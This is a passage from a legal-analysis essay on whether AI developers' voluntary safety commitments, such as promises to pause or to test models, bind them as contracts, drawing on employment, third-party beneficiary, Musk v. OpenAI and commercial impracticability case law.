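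Pacific Bell did not try to prove that the serious financial situation had arisen. It agreed not to offer evidence on the point and argued that it could end the policy anyway. The California Supreme Court agreed by four votes to three. The parties had accepted that a policy like this could become a contract when employees continued to work under it, since their work was consideration. But the majority held that an employer could end such a policy if it had no definite duration, as long as the employer:

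- had kept it for a reasonable time;
- gave reasonable notice;
- did not interfere with vested benefits, such as pensions that employees had already earned.

It found that Pacific Bell had done all of this. The company did not owe the managers a payment for the change, and they accepted the new terms by staying at work. The federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling then decided in its own *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* that the company had the right to end the policy as it did.

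The managers had argued that the policy had a definite duration because it was supposed to last until a particular kind of change occurred. The majority thought this condition was too vague, as nobody could reasonably measure whether a change had materially affected the business plan. Chief Justice Ronald George, writing for the three dissenters, found this baffling. Pacific Bell had never said that the condition was impossible to measure, and had conceded that it wasn't claiming to have met it. He objected that an employer could now promise in good times to keep its staff, then withdraw the promise in a downturn, just when the staff would need it.

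His objection applies quite well to a pause commitment. A promise to wait for safeguards is easy to keep when a developer has no dangerous models or is comfortably ahead, and matters most when waiting would let a rival overtake the developer. If the developer can withdraw the promise at that point, it's hard to see what people were supposed to rely on.

Under the majority's rule, however, a developer would only need to end the policy properly. It would not need to show that competition had made its promise impossible, or even very expensive, to keep. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it amended its policy under its general power to do so and did not claim that the conditions of its competitor clause had arisen. *Asmus* suggests that the company could do this even if its employees had a contractual right to the old policy.

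Anthropic's employees may not have had a contract that required a pause. Pacific Bell promised its managers that they would keep their jobs, which benefited them and gave them a reason to stay. A pause protects the public, and might even make an employee's shares less valuable. An employee could reply that strong safety rules were part of what the job offered, and that Anthropic used those rules to attract people who cared about safety. That is plausible, but to accept it, a court would have to go further than the court did for Pacific Bell's managers.

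If a court did find a contract with employees, *Asmus* would still restrict the developer. The California Supreme Court said that Pacific Bell had to obey its policy while the policy remained in force. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a required test in March and amended its policy in April would have broken its promise in March. The developer would also have to give reasonable notice before changing the policy. Pacific Bell gave almost six months' notice, after a general warning nearly two years earlier, and the majority called this more than reasonable. The court set no minimum, but a developer that published a new policy and applied it the same afternoon would have a much weaker case.

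The reasoning about vague conditions also gives developers an odd incentive to be vague, because a pause is harder to escape the more precisely a company describes when it will end. A company that promises to pause "until we have adequate safeguards" has probably made a promise of indefinite duration, which it can end with notice. If it promises to pause until a named laboratory certifies that a model has passed a named test, it has described an event that anyone can check, and may have to wait for it.

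Not every state follows California. The majority cited *Demasse v. ITT*, a 1999 decision in which the Arizona Supreme Court required the employee's agreement to such a change and something new in exchange, and held that staying at work was not enough. The Arizona judges worried that an employer could otherwise change its rules and fire someone under the new ones on the same day. A developer with staff in several states could therefore owe them different duties, even if they had all read the same web page.

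### Wal-Mart's code for its suppliers

Most of the people a safety policy protects don't work for the company that wrote it. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a claim by such outsiders. They worked in factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua that supplied Wal-Mart. In 1992 Wal-Mart had adopted a code of conduct for suppliers, covering matters such as pay, hours and child labour, and it included the code in its supply contracts. The company also told the public that it improved the lives of its suppliers' workers.

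The workers said that Wal-Mart did not check its suppliers' factories properly. According to their complaint, only eight per cent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and Wal-Mart pressed inspectors to write favourable reports about factories that broke the rules. They also said that its short deadlines and low prices forced suppliers to break the rules. The judges assumed for the appeal that all this was true, and still dismissed the case.

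The workers had no contract with Wal-Mart, so they argued that they were third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders whom a contract between others was made to benefit. Such people can sue only if the contracting parties intended them to have a right to performance. The code stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", including inspections, to monitor its standards. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Wal-Mart had kept a right to inspect but had not taken on a duty to do so. It relied on the heading above those words, "Right of Inspection", and on the fact that the code went on to set penalties for suppliers but none for Wal-Mart.

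The suppliers had clearly promised Wal-Mart that they would meet the standards, but the workers could not turn that into a promise by Wal-Mart. The inspections Wal-Mart had carried out did not help the workers either. The judges called the inspections gratuitous and held that they did not create a duty to protect anyone.

The most useful part of the decision for AI policies is its distinction between a right to inspect and a duty to inspect. Suppose a developer's contract with an outside evaluator says that the evaluator "will examine each major model before release". A judge would ask whether the developer must wait for the examination or only allow it, and what happens if the developer doesn't comply. A heading or the lack of a stated penalty could decide this. A member of the public trying to enforce the contract would also have to show that the developer and the evaluator meant to give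 the public a right to sue, which companies rarely want to do.

The comparison is imperfect because the workers blamed Wal-Mart for failing to stop other companies from mistreating them, whereas a developer makes and sells the model that may cause the harm. A victim might therefore have a negligence or statutory claim that the workers lacked, but that would not make the safety policy a contract.

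Some lawyers want courts to let more outsiders enforce contracts. *A Third-Party Beneficiary Theory of Corporate Liability for Labor Violations*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, proposes that workers use the law on third-party beneficiaries to hold large companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers. It starts from evidence that voluntary codes have not brought significant change. Voluntary AI commitments may also prove ineffective, but even this theory requires an existing contract.

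### OpenAI's founding promises in court

Elon Musk had a much better starting point than Wal-Mart's workers because he had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, which he helped to found as a non-profit in 2015. He later founded a rival, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in the federal court in Northern California, accusing them of abandoning the mission he had funded.

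Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's plans for a for-profit company while Musk's case continued, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical. Speaking to Fortune (2025), she compared the situation to that of a parent, who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

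In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California issued an order on 1 May 2025 rejecting Musk's argument that his emails with the founders between 2015 and 2019 amounted to an express contract, meaning one stated in words. But she let him argue that the parties had made an implied contract through their conduct, because he had alleged that he kept his side of an arrangement and OpenAI did not. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the claim would succeed if the allegations were true.

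Musk's claim about OpenAI's public statements did worse. In December 2015 OpenAI wrote on its website that it would benefit humanity without being constrained by a need to make money. Musk called this false advertising. But by his own account he had agreed to provide funding in June, six months before the statement appeared, and had helped to write it. The judge found no evidence that he had relied on it. Anyone who sues over a published safety policy will similarly have to show that they knew about it before they took the job or gave the money.

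Musk dropped the implied contract claim in October 2025, after the judge told him to choose between it and unjust enrichment, a claim for the return of a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. No jury therefore considered whether OpenAI had made a contract with him.

The remaining claims still depended on what OpenAI had promised. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that most of them could go to trial (FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* reproduces the order). Musk mainly argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which is property that someone must use for a stated charitable purpose. He said he had given the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and that it would be open source. OpenAI replied that he had made a general gift. The judge found enough evidence on both sides for a trial, and held that a donor like Musk could sue to enforce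 such a trust.

Musk, the donor with the best chance of enforcing OpenAI's early promises, based his case on its legal structure and openness, which are easier to check than whether it took enough care. He did not claim to have attached a safety condition to his donations, even though the founders had agreed early on that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and OpenAI's Charter later included the pledge to stop competing with a careful rival.

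The order also describes evidence that some of the private assurances were insincere. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its leaders committed to the non-profit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the structure, and Brockman said he would like to continue with it. In November, Brockman wrote in his notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they changed course three months later. The judge thought a jury could read this as an intention to deceive. Under California law, making a promise without meaning to keep it can be fraud. That rule would not cover a developer that honestly intended to pause and later changed its mind.

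Before the trial, the judge granted Musk's request to narrow the case from 26 claims to two (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce because his money had come without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not have to decide whether she was right, because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and also dismissed the related claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

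Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise, but the time limit matters for anyone with a similar complaint. OpenAI changed gradually over several years, and the jury believed that Musk had noticed enough of the change more than three years before he sued. Developers have often weakened their safety policies in small steps too, so an employee or donor who waits to see how bad the changes become may be too late to sue over the early ones.

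### Safety promises with something in return

OpenAI made some of its firmest safety promises to public officials while Musk's case was under way. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change.

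On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to the plan, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. In return, the company accepted conditions. Jennings announced several, including that the non-profit would appoint the new corporation's directors, and that the directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the non-profit could also require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds allowed the release.

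OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general look much more like a bargain than a policy on a website does. OpenAI got its restructuring without a court fight, and the attorneys general got commitments they had asked for. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that if Musk had undone the restructuring, California might no longer have been able to enforce the safety conditions. The attorneys general may not need to prove a contract, because they can use their ordinary powers over charities. But enforcement is up to them, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has ignored the conditions can complain to Jennings or Bonta and hope that one of them acts.

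The conditions Jennings announced contain no exception for competition. If directors may consider only the mission, they can't release an unsafe model just because the company is losing customers to Google. They might still argue that the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, would suffer if a reckless rival built it first. The committee's power to halt a release resembles Wal-Mart's right of inspection, because the conditions allow the committee to stop a model but don't specify when it must.

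Agreements on government testing are looser. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025), part of the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with them on testing and suggest improvements. Each side contributes something useful, so there is at least an exchange. But the parties called the agreements memoranda of understanding, a name people often use for arrangements they don't intend to be binding, and announced no penalty for a company that stops taking part.

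The British arrangements are clearer on this point. The UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which included work with the AI Security Institute, was expressly voluntary and not legally binding. Parties can exchange valuable things without making a contract if they agree that neither may sue. A developer that withdrew from such an arrangement because testing slowed it down would annoy the government but not need a legal excuse. As announced, neither country's arrangements require a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing, or specify what happens if a competitor refuses to take part.

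A contract with an outside evaluator could be much firmer than a published commitment. The developer provides access to its models and perhaps payment, and the evaluator does the work and usually agrees to keep secrets. If the developer then denies that access, the evaluator can sue, but it may not gain much because its loss might be only an unpaid fee or some wasted preparation. Companies rarely publish these contracts, so outsiders can seldom tell whether one requires the developer to wait for the results or lets it cancel when a rival releases something. Anthropic's public promise to admit embedded evaluators is separate from any contract it has signed with their employers.

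Customers and investors have more money at stake, and they have used it to bargain for other things. The FindLaw text of the January 2026 order describes OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, agreed to build a supercomputer and became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing. In return it got the right to as much as $20 billion in profits and an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. Microsoft bargained for these promises and could enforce them, and they give OpenAI reasons to keep producing models. OpenAI also assured Microsoft, in 2019 and again in later agreements, that the deal would not break any obligation to a third party. OpenAI had published its Charter only a year before the first assurance, so it evidently did not think the Charter prevented the deal.

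A large customer could bargain for safety in the same way, for example by paying for a model on condition that an outside laboratory tests it first. The developer would then owe that customer the test, and a faster rival would not by itself excuse the developer from it. The table compares such a promise with a typical published policy.

| | Voluntary commitment | Bargained contract |
|---|---|---|
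| Promisee | The public in general | A particular party, such as a customer, an evaluator or a state |
| Exchange | The developer asks for nothing in return | Each side gives something for the other's promise or act |
| Power to amend | The developer can usually change it alone, though it may owe employees notice | The other side must normally agree, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Remedy | Mostly public criticism; sometimes compensation for a person who reasonably relied on it | Usually compensation; occasionally a court order to perform |
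| Need for an excuse | None, unless reliance or employment has created a legal duty | Yes, if the developer does not do what it promised |

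## What must a party prove to be excused for impracticability?

A party that pleads impracticability must prove that an event after the date of the contract made its promise unreasonably hard to keep. It must also prove that both sides had assumed the event would not happen, and that the party itself neither caused the event nor accepted the risk of it. Courts rarely find all of this. For example, if a bank has paid a developer to have an outside laboratory test a model before release, the developer must meet all these conditions before it can skip the test without owing damages.

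By default, a party must do what it promised, even if this turns out to be much harder than it expected. *Revolting Developments* (Wirtz, 2012) describes the case of Leonard, a builder who agreed in 1868 to put up a building in St Paul, Minnesota. It collapsed at three storeys, and collapsed again when he tried to rebuild it, because the site was quicksand. The court held that he should have drained the land, and that if he wanted to be excused in such a case, he should have bargained for a contract term that said so.

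### How the excuse grew

English judges had already made an exception in *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863). Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use the Surrey Gardens Music Hall in London for four days of concerts. The hall burned down before the first concert, through no fault of Caldwell's, and Taylor sued for the money he had spent on preparations. The court compared the case to a contract that requires a particular person's work, where the duty ends if that person dies (Johnston 2025, *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*). Both men had contracted on the basis that the hall would still exist, so Caldwell owed nothing.

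*Taylor* excuses a party only when performance has become impossible. The California Supreme Court went further in *Mineral Park v. Howard* (1916). Contractors building a bridge had agreed to take all the gravel they needed from Mineral Park's land. They took about half of it and stopped when they reached the water table. Plenty of gravel remained below, but extracting it would have cost ten to twelve times the usual amount. The court excused them, treating gravel at that price as if it were not there. It defined an impracticable act as one that a party can do only "at an excessive and unreasonable cost", but warned that costing more than the party had expected was not enough.

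The D.C. Circuit adopted that definition in *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966). On 2 October 1956 Transatlantic, a shipping company, had agreed to carry wheat for the US government from the Gulf coast to Iran for $305,842.92. The contract named no route, but ships normally went through the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. The ship left Texas on 27 October. Within a week Israel, Britain and France had invaded Egypt, and Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken vessels. The ship went round the Cape of Good Hope instead, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. Transatlantic sued for the extra cost, which it put at $43,972, about 14 per cent of the price.

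The court set out three steps for a party claiming the excuse:

1. Something unexpected must have happened.
2. Neither the agreement nor custom may have already settled who bears the risk.
3. The event must have made performance commercially impracticable.

Transatlantic passed the first step because both sides had expected the ship to use the canal. It also passed the second, because although everyone in shipping knew that the canal might become dangerous, the court did not accept that knowing about a risk always means agreeing to bear it. The court explained that people leave things out of contracts because they can't agree on them, or "often simply because they are too busy". But Transatlantic had shown that it was willing to take on abnormal risks, so the court judged the third step more strictly, and the company failed it. The longer route did not endanger the wheat, the ship and crew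 were fit for it, a shipowner was at least as able as the government to buy insurance, and the only remaining hardship was the extra 14 per cent in cost.

### The elements today

Under section 261 of the Restatement, published in 1981, a party's duty ends if its performance is made impracticable, without its fault, by "an event the non-occurrence of which was a basic assumption" of the contract, unless the contract's language or the circumstances indicate otherwise. Section 2-615 of the UCC applies almost the same test to a seller who delivers goods late or not at all. A bank that uses a model over the internet is probably buying a service, so a judge would most likely start from the Restatement. The choice makes little difference to the elements, although Camero (2015) notes in *Mission Impracticable* that the UCC's text mentions only sellers and that courts disagree about whether buyers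 can use it too.

The event must come after the contract. In *Mineral Park* the water was already there when the parties signed, and the Restatement now covers such cases in a separate section, where excuse depends partly on whether the party had reason to know about the problem. If a rival is already far ahead when a developer promises to test its model, the developer can't treat that lead as a new event and would have to point to something the rival did later.

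A basic assumption is something both parties took for granted. Wirtz illustrates this with a manufacturer that needs thallium, a rare metal, and knows that governments sometimes nationalise mines. It turns down suppliers who want the right to raise their prices and picks one that promises a fixed price without conditions. If a government then nationalises the mines, the supplier can't say that both sides had assumed this would not happen, because the manufacturer chose the contract to protect itself against that risk. Similarly, a customer might pay a developer to wait for safeguards because it expects other companies to rush.

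Wirtz would nevertheless drop the requirement that both sides share the assumption, because a supplier often cannot prove what its customer was thinking. He would ask only whether the supplier's own assumption was reasonable. But he concedes that this change could hurt a customer that foresaw more than its supplier did, which is a good reason to keep the requirement in cases about safety promises.

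To be excused for impracticability, a party must show more than its own inability to perform. *Seitz v. Mark-O-Lite*, a 1986 New Jersey case in Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach*, concerned a company that had agreed to restore a theatre's neon sign for $12,800. The only employee who could do the detailed metalwork went into hospital, and other firms wanted $18,000 to $20,000. The judge distinguished between "the thing cannot be done" and "I cannot do it", and held that only the first is an excuse. The contract did not require that particular employee, so the company had to pay $7,200, the difference between its price and what the customer paid another firm. Similarly, a developer whose own safety testers had resigned would probably not be excused if outside testers could do the work.

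The judge also looks at what the party specifically promised to do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many shops and restaurants argued that lockdowns excused them from paying rent. Johnston found that most courts rejected this argument because the tenants had promised to pay money and the lockdowns did not stop them from doing so. The tenants had lost much of their income, but the landlords had not promised them customers.

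The party must also be free of fault, which mostly rules out people who caused the problem themselves. Wirtz gives the example of a railway that had agreed to pay to use another railway's passenger terminal in Chicago for ten years. After Amtrak, the national passenger company, was created, the railway handed over its passenger trains and stopped paying. It pleaded frustration of purpose, which has the same fault rule, and lost because giving up the trains was its own business decision. A developer that spent all its money on new data centres and then said it could not afford to pause would have a similar problem, especially if it had promised to keep enough in reserve.

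Finally, the party must not have accepted the risk. Some contracts say that a party must perform whatever happens, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" clause. A court can also infer from a party's behavior that it accepted the risk. In *United States v. Wegematic* (1966), a manufacturer sold the government a computer system that was still in development and described it as "truly revolutionary". It then missed the deadline and blamed unforeseen engineering difficulties. Judge Henry Friendly held that a company that advertises a breakthrough takes the risk that the breakthrough won't happen. Otherwise, the company could promise what were only "aspirations", hold the customer to the deal if they came true, and be excused if they didn't.

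*Wegematic* is probably the most useful of these cases for AI developers, which often promise things that nobody has yet built. If a developer promises a customer that it will have a safeguard ready before it releases its next model, it has probably accepted the risk that the safeguard will be harder to build than it expected.

### How often does the defence succeed?

The party seeking the excuse must prove it, so a developer that relies on impracticability loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a 1987 case about an opera company, quoted by Wirtz, a federal appeals court required that party to prove that an event occurred, that the contract rested on a basic assumption that it would not occur, and that it made performance impracticable. A Delaware court held in 1989 that the party must also show that it had not agreed to perform regardless.

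There is no national count of how often the defence succeeds, but Johnston has one for New York, whose law large businesses often choose for their contracts. In the leading case there, *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), a company had leased an empty supermarket to use as a roller-skating rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. Because of an insurance crisis, it could get no more than $500,000, but the court refused to excuse it. Johnston found 195 later New York cases that cited or discussed *Kel Kim*. Only one excused a party, and in that case a court order in a family dispute had forbidden the parties to have contact with each other.

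The true success rate is probably better than one in 195. A court can cite *Kel Kim* in a case it decides on other grounds, and a party with a strong excuse may settle before a judge rules on it. New York's test is also stricter than the Restatement's, because it requires performance to be objectively impossible. But courts across the country had a chance to be more generous during the pandemic, and very few were. Bix (2022) likewise concludes in *COVID Concerns* that judges read these doctrines narrowly and rarely gave people the relief they hoped for.

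Johnston thinks the judges are right. People make contracts partly to be safe from future surprises, and an easy excuse would reduce that safety. It would also reward carelessness. A farmer who has to repay a loan whatever the weather has a reason to plant some drought-resistant crops, and she would plant fewer of them if a drought cancelled the debt. Similarly, a developer that expects a court to release it from a pause has less reason to save up for one. Wirtz is more sympathetic to the people who make promises. He points out that some don't know to ask for protection, and others ask and are refused. That is a fair defence of the inexperienced builder in St Paul, but it is weaker for large AI developers, which employ plenty of lawyers.

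Courts have been more lenient with some parties who broke a contract to protect others. *The Social Cost of Contract* (Hoffman and Hwang, 2021) collects cases in which performance had become dangerous to the public, such as holding a large wedding during the pandemic. Judges sometimes rejected or reinterpreted these contracts so that the cautious party did not bear the whole loss. Johnston objects that courts have no objective way to decide when harm to outsiders justifies this. If this approach is sound, it would help a developer that delivered a model late because tests showed it was dangerous, but not one that wanted to skip promised tests, because the promise to test protects the public.

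### What a successful party gets

A party with a valid excuse owes no damages, but it may have to give back some of what it gained from the contract. The D.C. Circuit said Transatlantic would have lost even if the canal's closure had been a valid excuse, because it had taken the full contract price and also asked for the extra cost. If the contract had ended, the company should have given up the price and claimed the fair value of the whole voyage. So if the bank paid a developer extra for a safety test and a court excused the developer from the test, the bank could probably get that money back.

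The excuse may also be temporary. Under section 269 of the Restatement, an event that makes performance temporarily impracticable only suspends the duty. The duty ends for good only if performing later would be materially more burdensome than it would have been without the interruption. Suppose a developer has a binding contract not to train a larger model until certain safeguards exist, and a judge decides that a rival's reckless release excuses it. If the rival withdraws its model two months later, the developer might have to stop training again. It could argue that stopping would now be much more expensive because it had since hired staff and signed up customers for the new model. A judge might not accept that argument, since the developer chose to do those things while its duty was only suspended.

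Under Section 270, a party that can't perform part of its promise must still perform the rest if it can do substantially what it agreed to, perhaps with a reasonable substitute for the missing part. A developer might have promised to have one laboratory test a model for help with biological weapons and another test it for hacking. If the second laboratory closed and nobody could replace it, the developer would still owe the biological test, and probably whatever hacking tests it could arrange another way.

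The UCC has a similar rule for goods, which could matter to companies that sell AI chips. The version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes requires a seller that can deliver only part of what it owes to divide its supply among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way and promptly tell them how much to expect.

### Government orders and force majeure clauses

A government order makes the defence much easier to prove. Under section 264 of the Restatement, if a party can't perform because it must obey a government regulation or order, the absence of that regulation or order counts as a basic assumption of the contract. *What to Know About Force Majeure Clauses in Light of COVID-19*, by the law firm Royston Rayzor, gives the example of a gym that closes because the state has ordered all gyms to shut. The UCC similarly protects a seller who obeys an American or foreign order in good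 faith, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. The party must still be free of fault and must not have accepted the risk.

If the US government ordered a developer to withhold a dangerous model, the developer would have a good defense against customers who had paid for it. To be excused from a promised pause on the same ground, it would need a government order to proceed, such as a legal demand that it supply the model to the armed forces. Political encouragement, such as President Trump's talk of a race with China, is not enough.

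Parties can also write their own excuses into a contract with a force majeure clause. *Policy and Contract Working in Tandem* (2023) describes this as a bargained-for term that relieves one party when something happens that neither could anticipate or control. Unlike impracticability, which applies unless the contract rules it out, a force majeure clause applies only if the parties include it. They can use it to excuse a delay that would never count as impracticable, or to require that some duties be performed despite any disaster. Many of the leases that Johnston studied excused both sides during government restrictions but still required the tenant to pay rent.

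Judges tend to read these clauses narrowly. The skating rink's lease listed strikes, riots, war, bad weather and several other events, followed by "other similar causes beyond the control of such party". The New York court held that an insurance shortage was not similar enough. The New Jersey sign company's clause covered anything beyond the company's control, but the judge held that it did not cover an employee's illness.

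Courts differ on how the general doctrine applies when a force majeure clause fails to excuse a party. The New Jersey judge then considered the doctrine separately. Johnston argues that the clause should replace the doctrine altogether, because the parties have already chosen their excuses. A federal judge in New York took a position between these two when Gap, the clothing company, stopped paying rent on two Manhattan stores in 2020. The lease mentioned government controls during public emergencies, and the judge treated this as evidence that the pandemic restrictions were not wholly unforeseeable.

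A competitor clause in a bargained contract would give the developer an excuse that the general law might refuse, but a judge would probably limit that excuse to the kind of rival the clause describes.

### Other legal systems

English law uses "frustration" both for what Americans call impracticability and for what they call frustration of purpose. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to put up 78 houses for a local council in eight months. Because of labour shortages, the work took 22 months and cost much more than planned. The House of Lords held the builder to the contract price. It reasoned that a contract is frustrated only if events have made the duty radically different from what the party promised, and building the same houses slowly did not meet that test. A frustrated contract ends automatically for both sides. Judges can order some payments to adjust for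 money already spent or benefits received, but they can't write new terms for the future.

German and French judges can revise a contract when circumstances change. Section 313 of the German Civil Code applies when circumstances that formed the basis of a contract have changed seriously, and the parties would have made a different contract, or none, had they foreseen the change. A party can then demand an adjustment if holding it to the original terms would be unreasonable, given how the contract and the law divide the risks. It can withdraw only if adjustment is impossible or unreasonable. Under article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, a party can ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change has made performance excessively onerous and it had not accepted the risk. If the talks fail, a judge can eventually revise the contract or end it. American judges very rarely revise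 contracts for changed circumstances. A federal judge rewrote a price formula for Alcoa, the aluminium producer, in 1980, but Wirtz found few similar decisions.

The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, have a similar rule for what they call hardship. They apply mainly when the parties to an international contract choose them. An event must have fundamentally altered the balance of the contract, and the party must not have accepted the risk or been able to take it into account beforehand. A developer that met this test might get a shorter pause or a simpler evaluation instead of being fully excused from its promise. But under both the UNIDROIT rules and the French code, asking to renegotiate does not by itself let a party stop performing, so the developer would ordinarily have to keep pausing while it negotiated.

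## Do higher costs or a faster rival count as an excuse?

A developer under pressure from its rivals could usually still run a promised test or stop a training run. Its complaint would be that waiting could lose it money, because competitors could release better models and take its customers. American judges have nearly always rejected similar complaints from companies that traded in milk, jet fuel, uranium and coal.

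The UCC's official comments explain the code's rules, but legislatures do not always adopt the comments. Under comment 4 to section 2-615, "Increased cost alone does not excuse performance". The seller is excused only if the increase comes from an unforeseen event that changes the essential nature of what it promised to do. A rise or collapse in the market is not enough either, because companies agree on fixed prices precisely to cover that risk. The comment contrasts these ordinary changes with a severe shortage caused by a war, an embargo, a crop failure or the unexpected shutdown of a major source of supply.

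The Restatement takes the same approach to contracts of every kind. Under comment b to section 261, the parties do not ordinarily treat the current state of the market, or their own financial health, as a basic assumption. Under comment d, higher wages, materials or building costs do not make performance impracticable unless the increase is "well beyond the normal range". If a developer promises a bank that an outside laboratory will test its next model, the developer would normally remain bound even if the laboratory doubled its fees or a rival's release halved the developer's sales.

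### Companies that pleaded higher costs

Many of the leading cases date from the 1970s, when an oil crisis and high inflation made long-term contracts bad deals for sellers. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist.* (1974), a New York trial court refused to release a dealer that had promised to supply schools with milk for a year at a fixed price. The dealer blamed the rise in milk prices on poor harvests and a huge sale of American grain to Russia. The judge said that the school district had wanted a fixed price to plan its budget, and would have been bound by the contract if milk had become cheaper. The price had also risen by almost 10 per cent before the parties signed, so the dealer had some warning.

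In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dealt with a much bigger cost shock. Gulf had agreed in 1972 to supply jet fuel at a price that followed the published price of a particular Texan crude oil. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, then raised its prices sharply, while American price controls held the published Texan price down. Gulf told Eastern to pay more or lose its supply within fifteen days. The judge found that Gulf had not proved any loss. Its figures for the cost of oil included profits from sales between parts of the company, and it had its best year ever in 1973 and a better one in 1974. He ordered Gulf to keep supplying the fuel.

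In *Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa refused to raise the price in a uranium producer's 1973 contract. The court accepted that the producer, Atlas, was losing money on the contract and that nobody could have predicted how far costs would rise. But some of the increase was Atlas's own doing. The market price of uranium had risen about sevenfold, which made it worthwhile for producers to process poorer ore, at a higher cost, to sell under new contracts. Atlas reorganised its evidence to separate the causes, but the judge thought the remaining increase was too small. He also noted that Atlas had made up for its losses through highly profitable later contracts. The Eighth Circuit later reversed the judgment on other grounds, so the decision is useful mainly for its reasoning.

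A federal judge in Pennsylvania was equally strict in *Publicker v. Union Carbide* (1975), in which a chemical company had agreed to a ceiling on the price of ethanol. Another federal judge, in the Western District of Pennsylvania, summarised that case in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (1980), usually called *Alcoa*, but granted the aluminum company relief.

Two other cases concern a weak market. In *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986), the Seventh Circuit considered an electric utility that no longer wanted the coal it had agreed to buy. In *Karl Wendt v. International Harvester* (1991), a manufacturer sold its farm-equipment business during a severe slump, and the buyer did not take on one of the manufacturer's dealers. A jury accepted the manufacturer's impracticability defense. The Sixth Circuit overturned the verdict because neither a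 bad market nor a company's own heavy losses upset a basic assumption of the contract.

| Case | What changed | Size of the increase or loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maple Farms* | Raw milk became dearer | 23% in six months; expected loss of $7,350.55 | The dealer had no excuse |
| *Eastern Air Lines* | OPEC raised the price of oil | About 400% on the world market; Gulf proved no loss | Gulf had to keep supplying |
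| *Publicker* | Raw materials for ethanol became dearer | Cost rose from 21.2 to 37.2 cents a gallon; expected loss of $5.8 million | The seller had no excuse |
| *Iowa Electric* | Uranium became dearer to produce | Cost 52.2% above the contract price; loss of about $2.67 million | The judge refused to raise the price |
| *Carbon County* | Other utilities sold cheaper electricity | Contract price of coal had risen from $24 to $44 a ton | The utility owed $181 million |
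| *Karl Wendt* | Demand for farm equipment slumped | Heavy losses across the business | The manufacturer had no excuse |
| *Alcoa* | Electricity costs outran the contract's price index | Expected loss of more than $75 million | The judge rewrote the price |

No fixed percentage separates a bad bargain from an impracticable one. The *Publicker* judge knew of no case in which a cost increase of less than 100 per cent had been enough for an excuse, but an Oregon court, cited in *Eastern Air Lines*, refused to excuse a party whose costs had doubled. The gravel in *Mineral Park* would have cost ten to twelve times the usual amount. In a 1990 article on these cases, *Expectations, Loss Distribution and Commercial Impracticability*, Walt complains that "impracticable" is too vague to explain why some increases count and others do not.

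The cause of a cost increase seems to matter as well as its size. The State Bar of Michigan describes a case about a tanker that had been in a collision. The repairs would have cost $1.5 million, twice the ship's value before the collision, and the court excused the company that had agreed to repair it. The accident had changed the job, whereas the milk dealer had to deliver the same milk at a higher cost.

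This body of law would be especially hard for a pausing developer to use, because most of what it loses is profit it might have made. Walt found that courts rarely excuse a seller, and then only when performance would mean a large out-of-pocket loss, not merely when the market offers a better price than the contract. A developer that could earn billions by releasing a model it has promised to hold back is in much the same position as a seller who could get a better price elsewhere. It would also have expenses during a pause, such as wages and rent for data centres, but it would have most of those anyway. If its other products were selling well, a judge might compare it to Gulf, which had record profits, and be less willing to excuse it.

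### How Alcoa got a new price

In 1967 Alcoa, the aluminium producer, agreed to turn Essex's alumina (a powder refined from ore) into molten aluminium at a plant in Indiana. The contract was to run until the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it for another five years. Essex wanted a long-term supply for its wire factory, and Alcoa wanted a steady profit of about four cents a pound.

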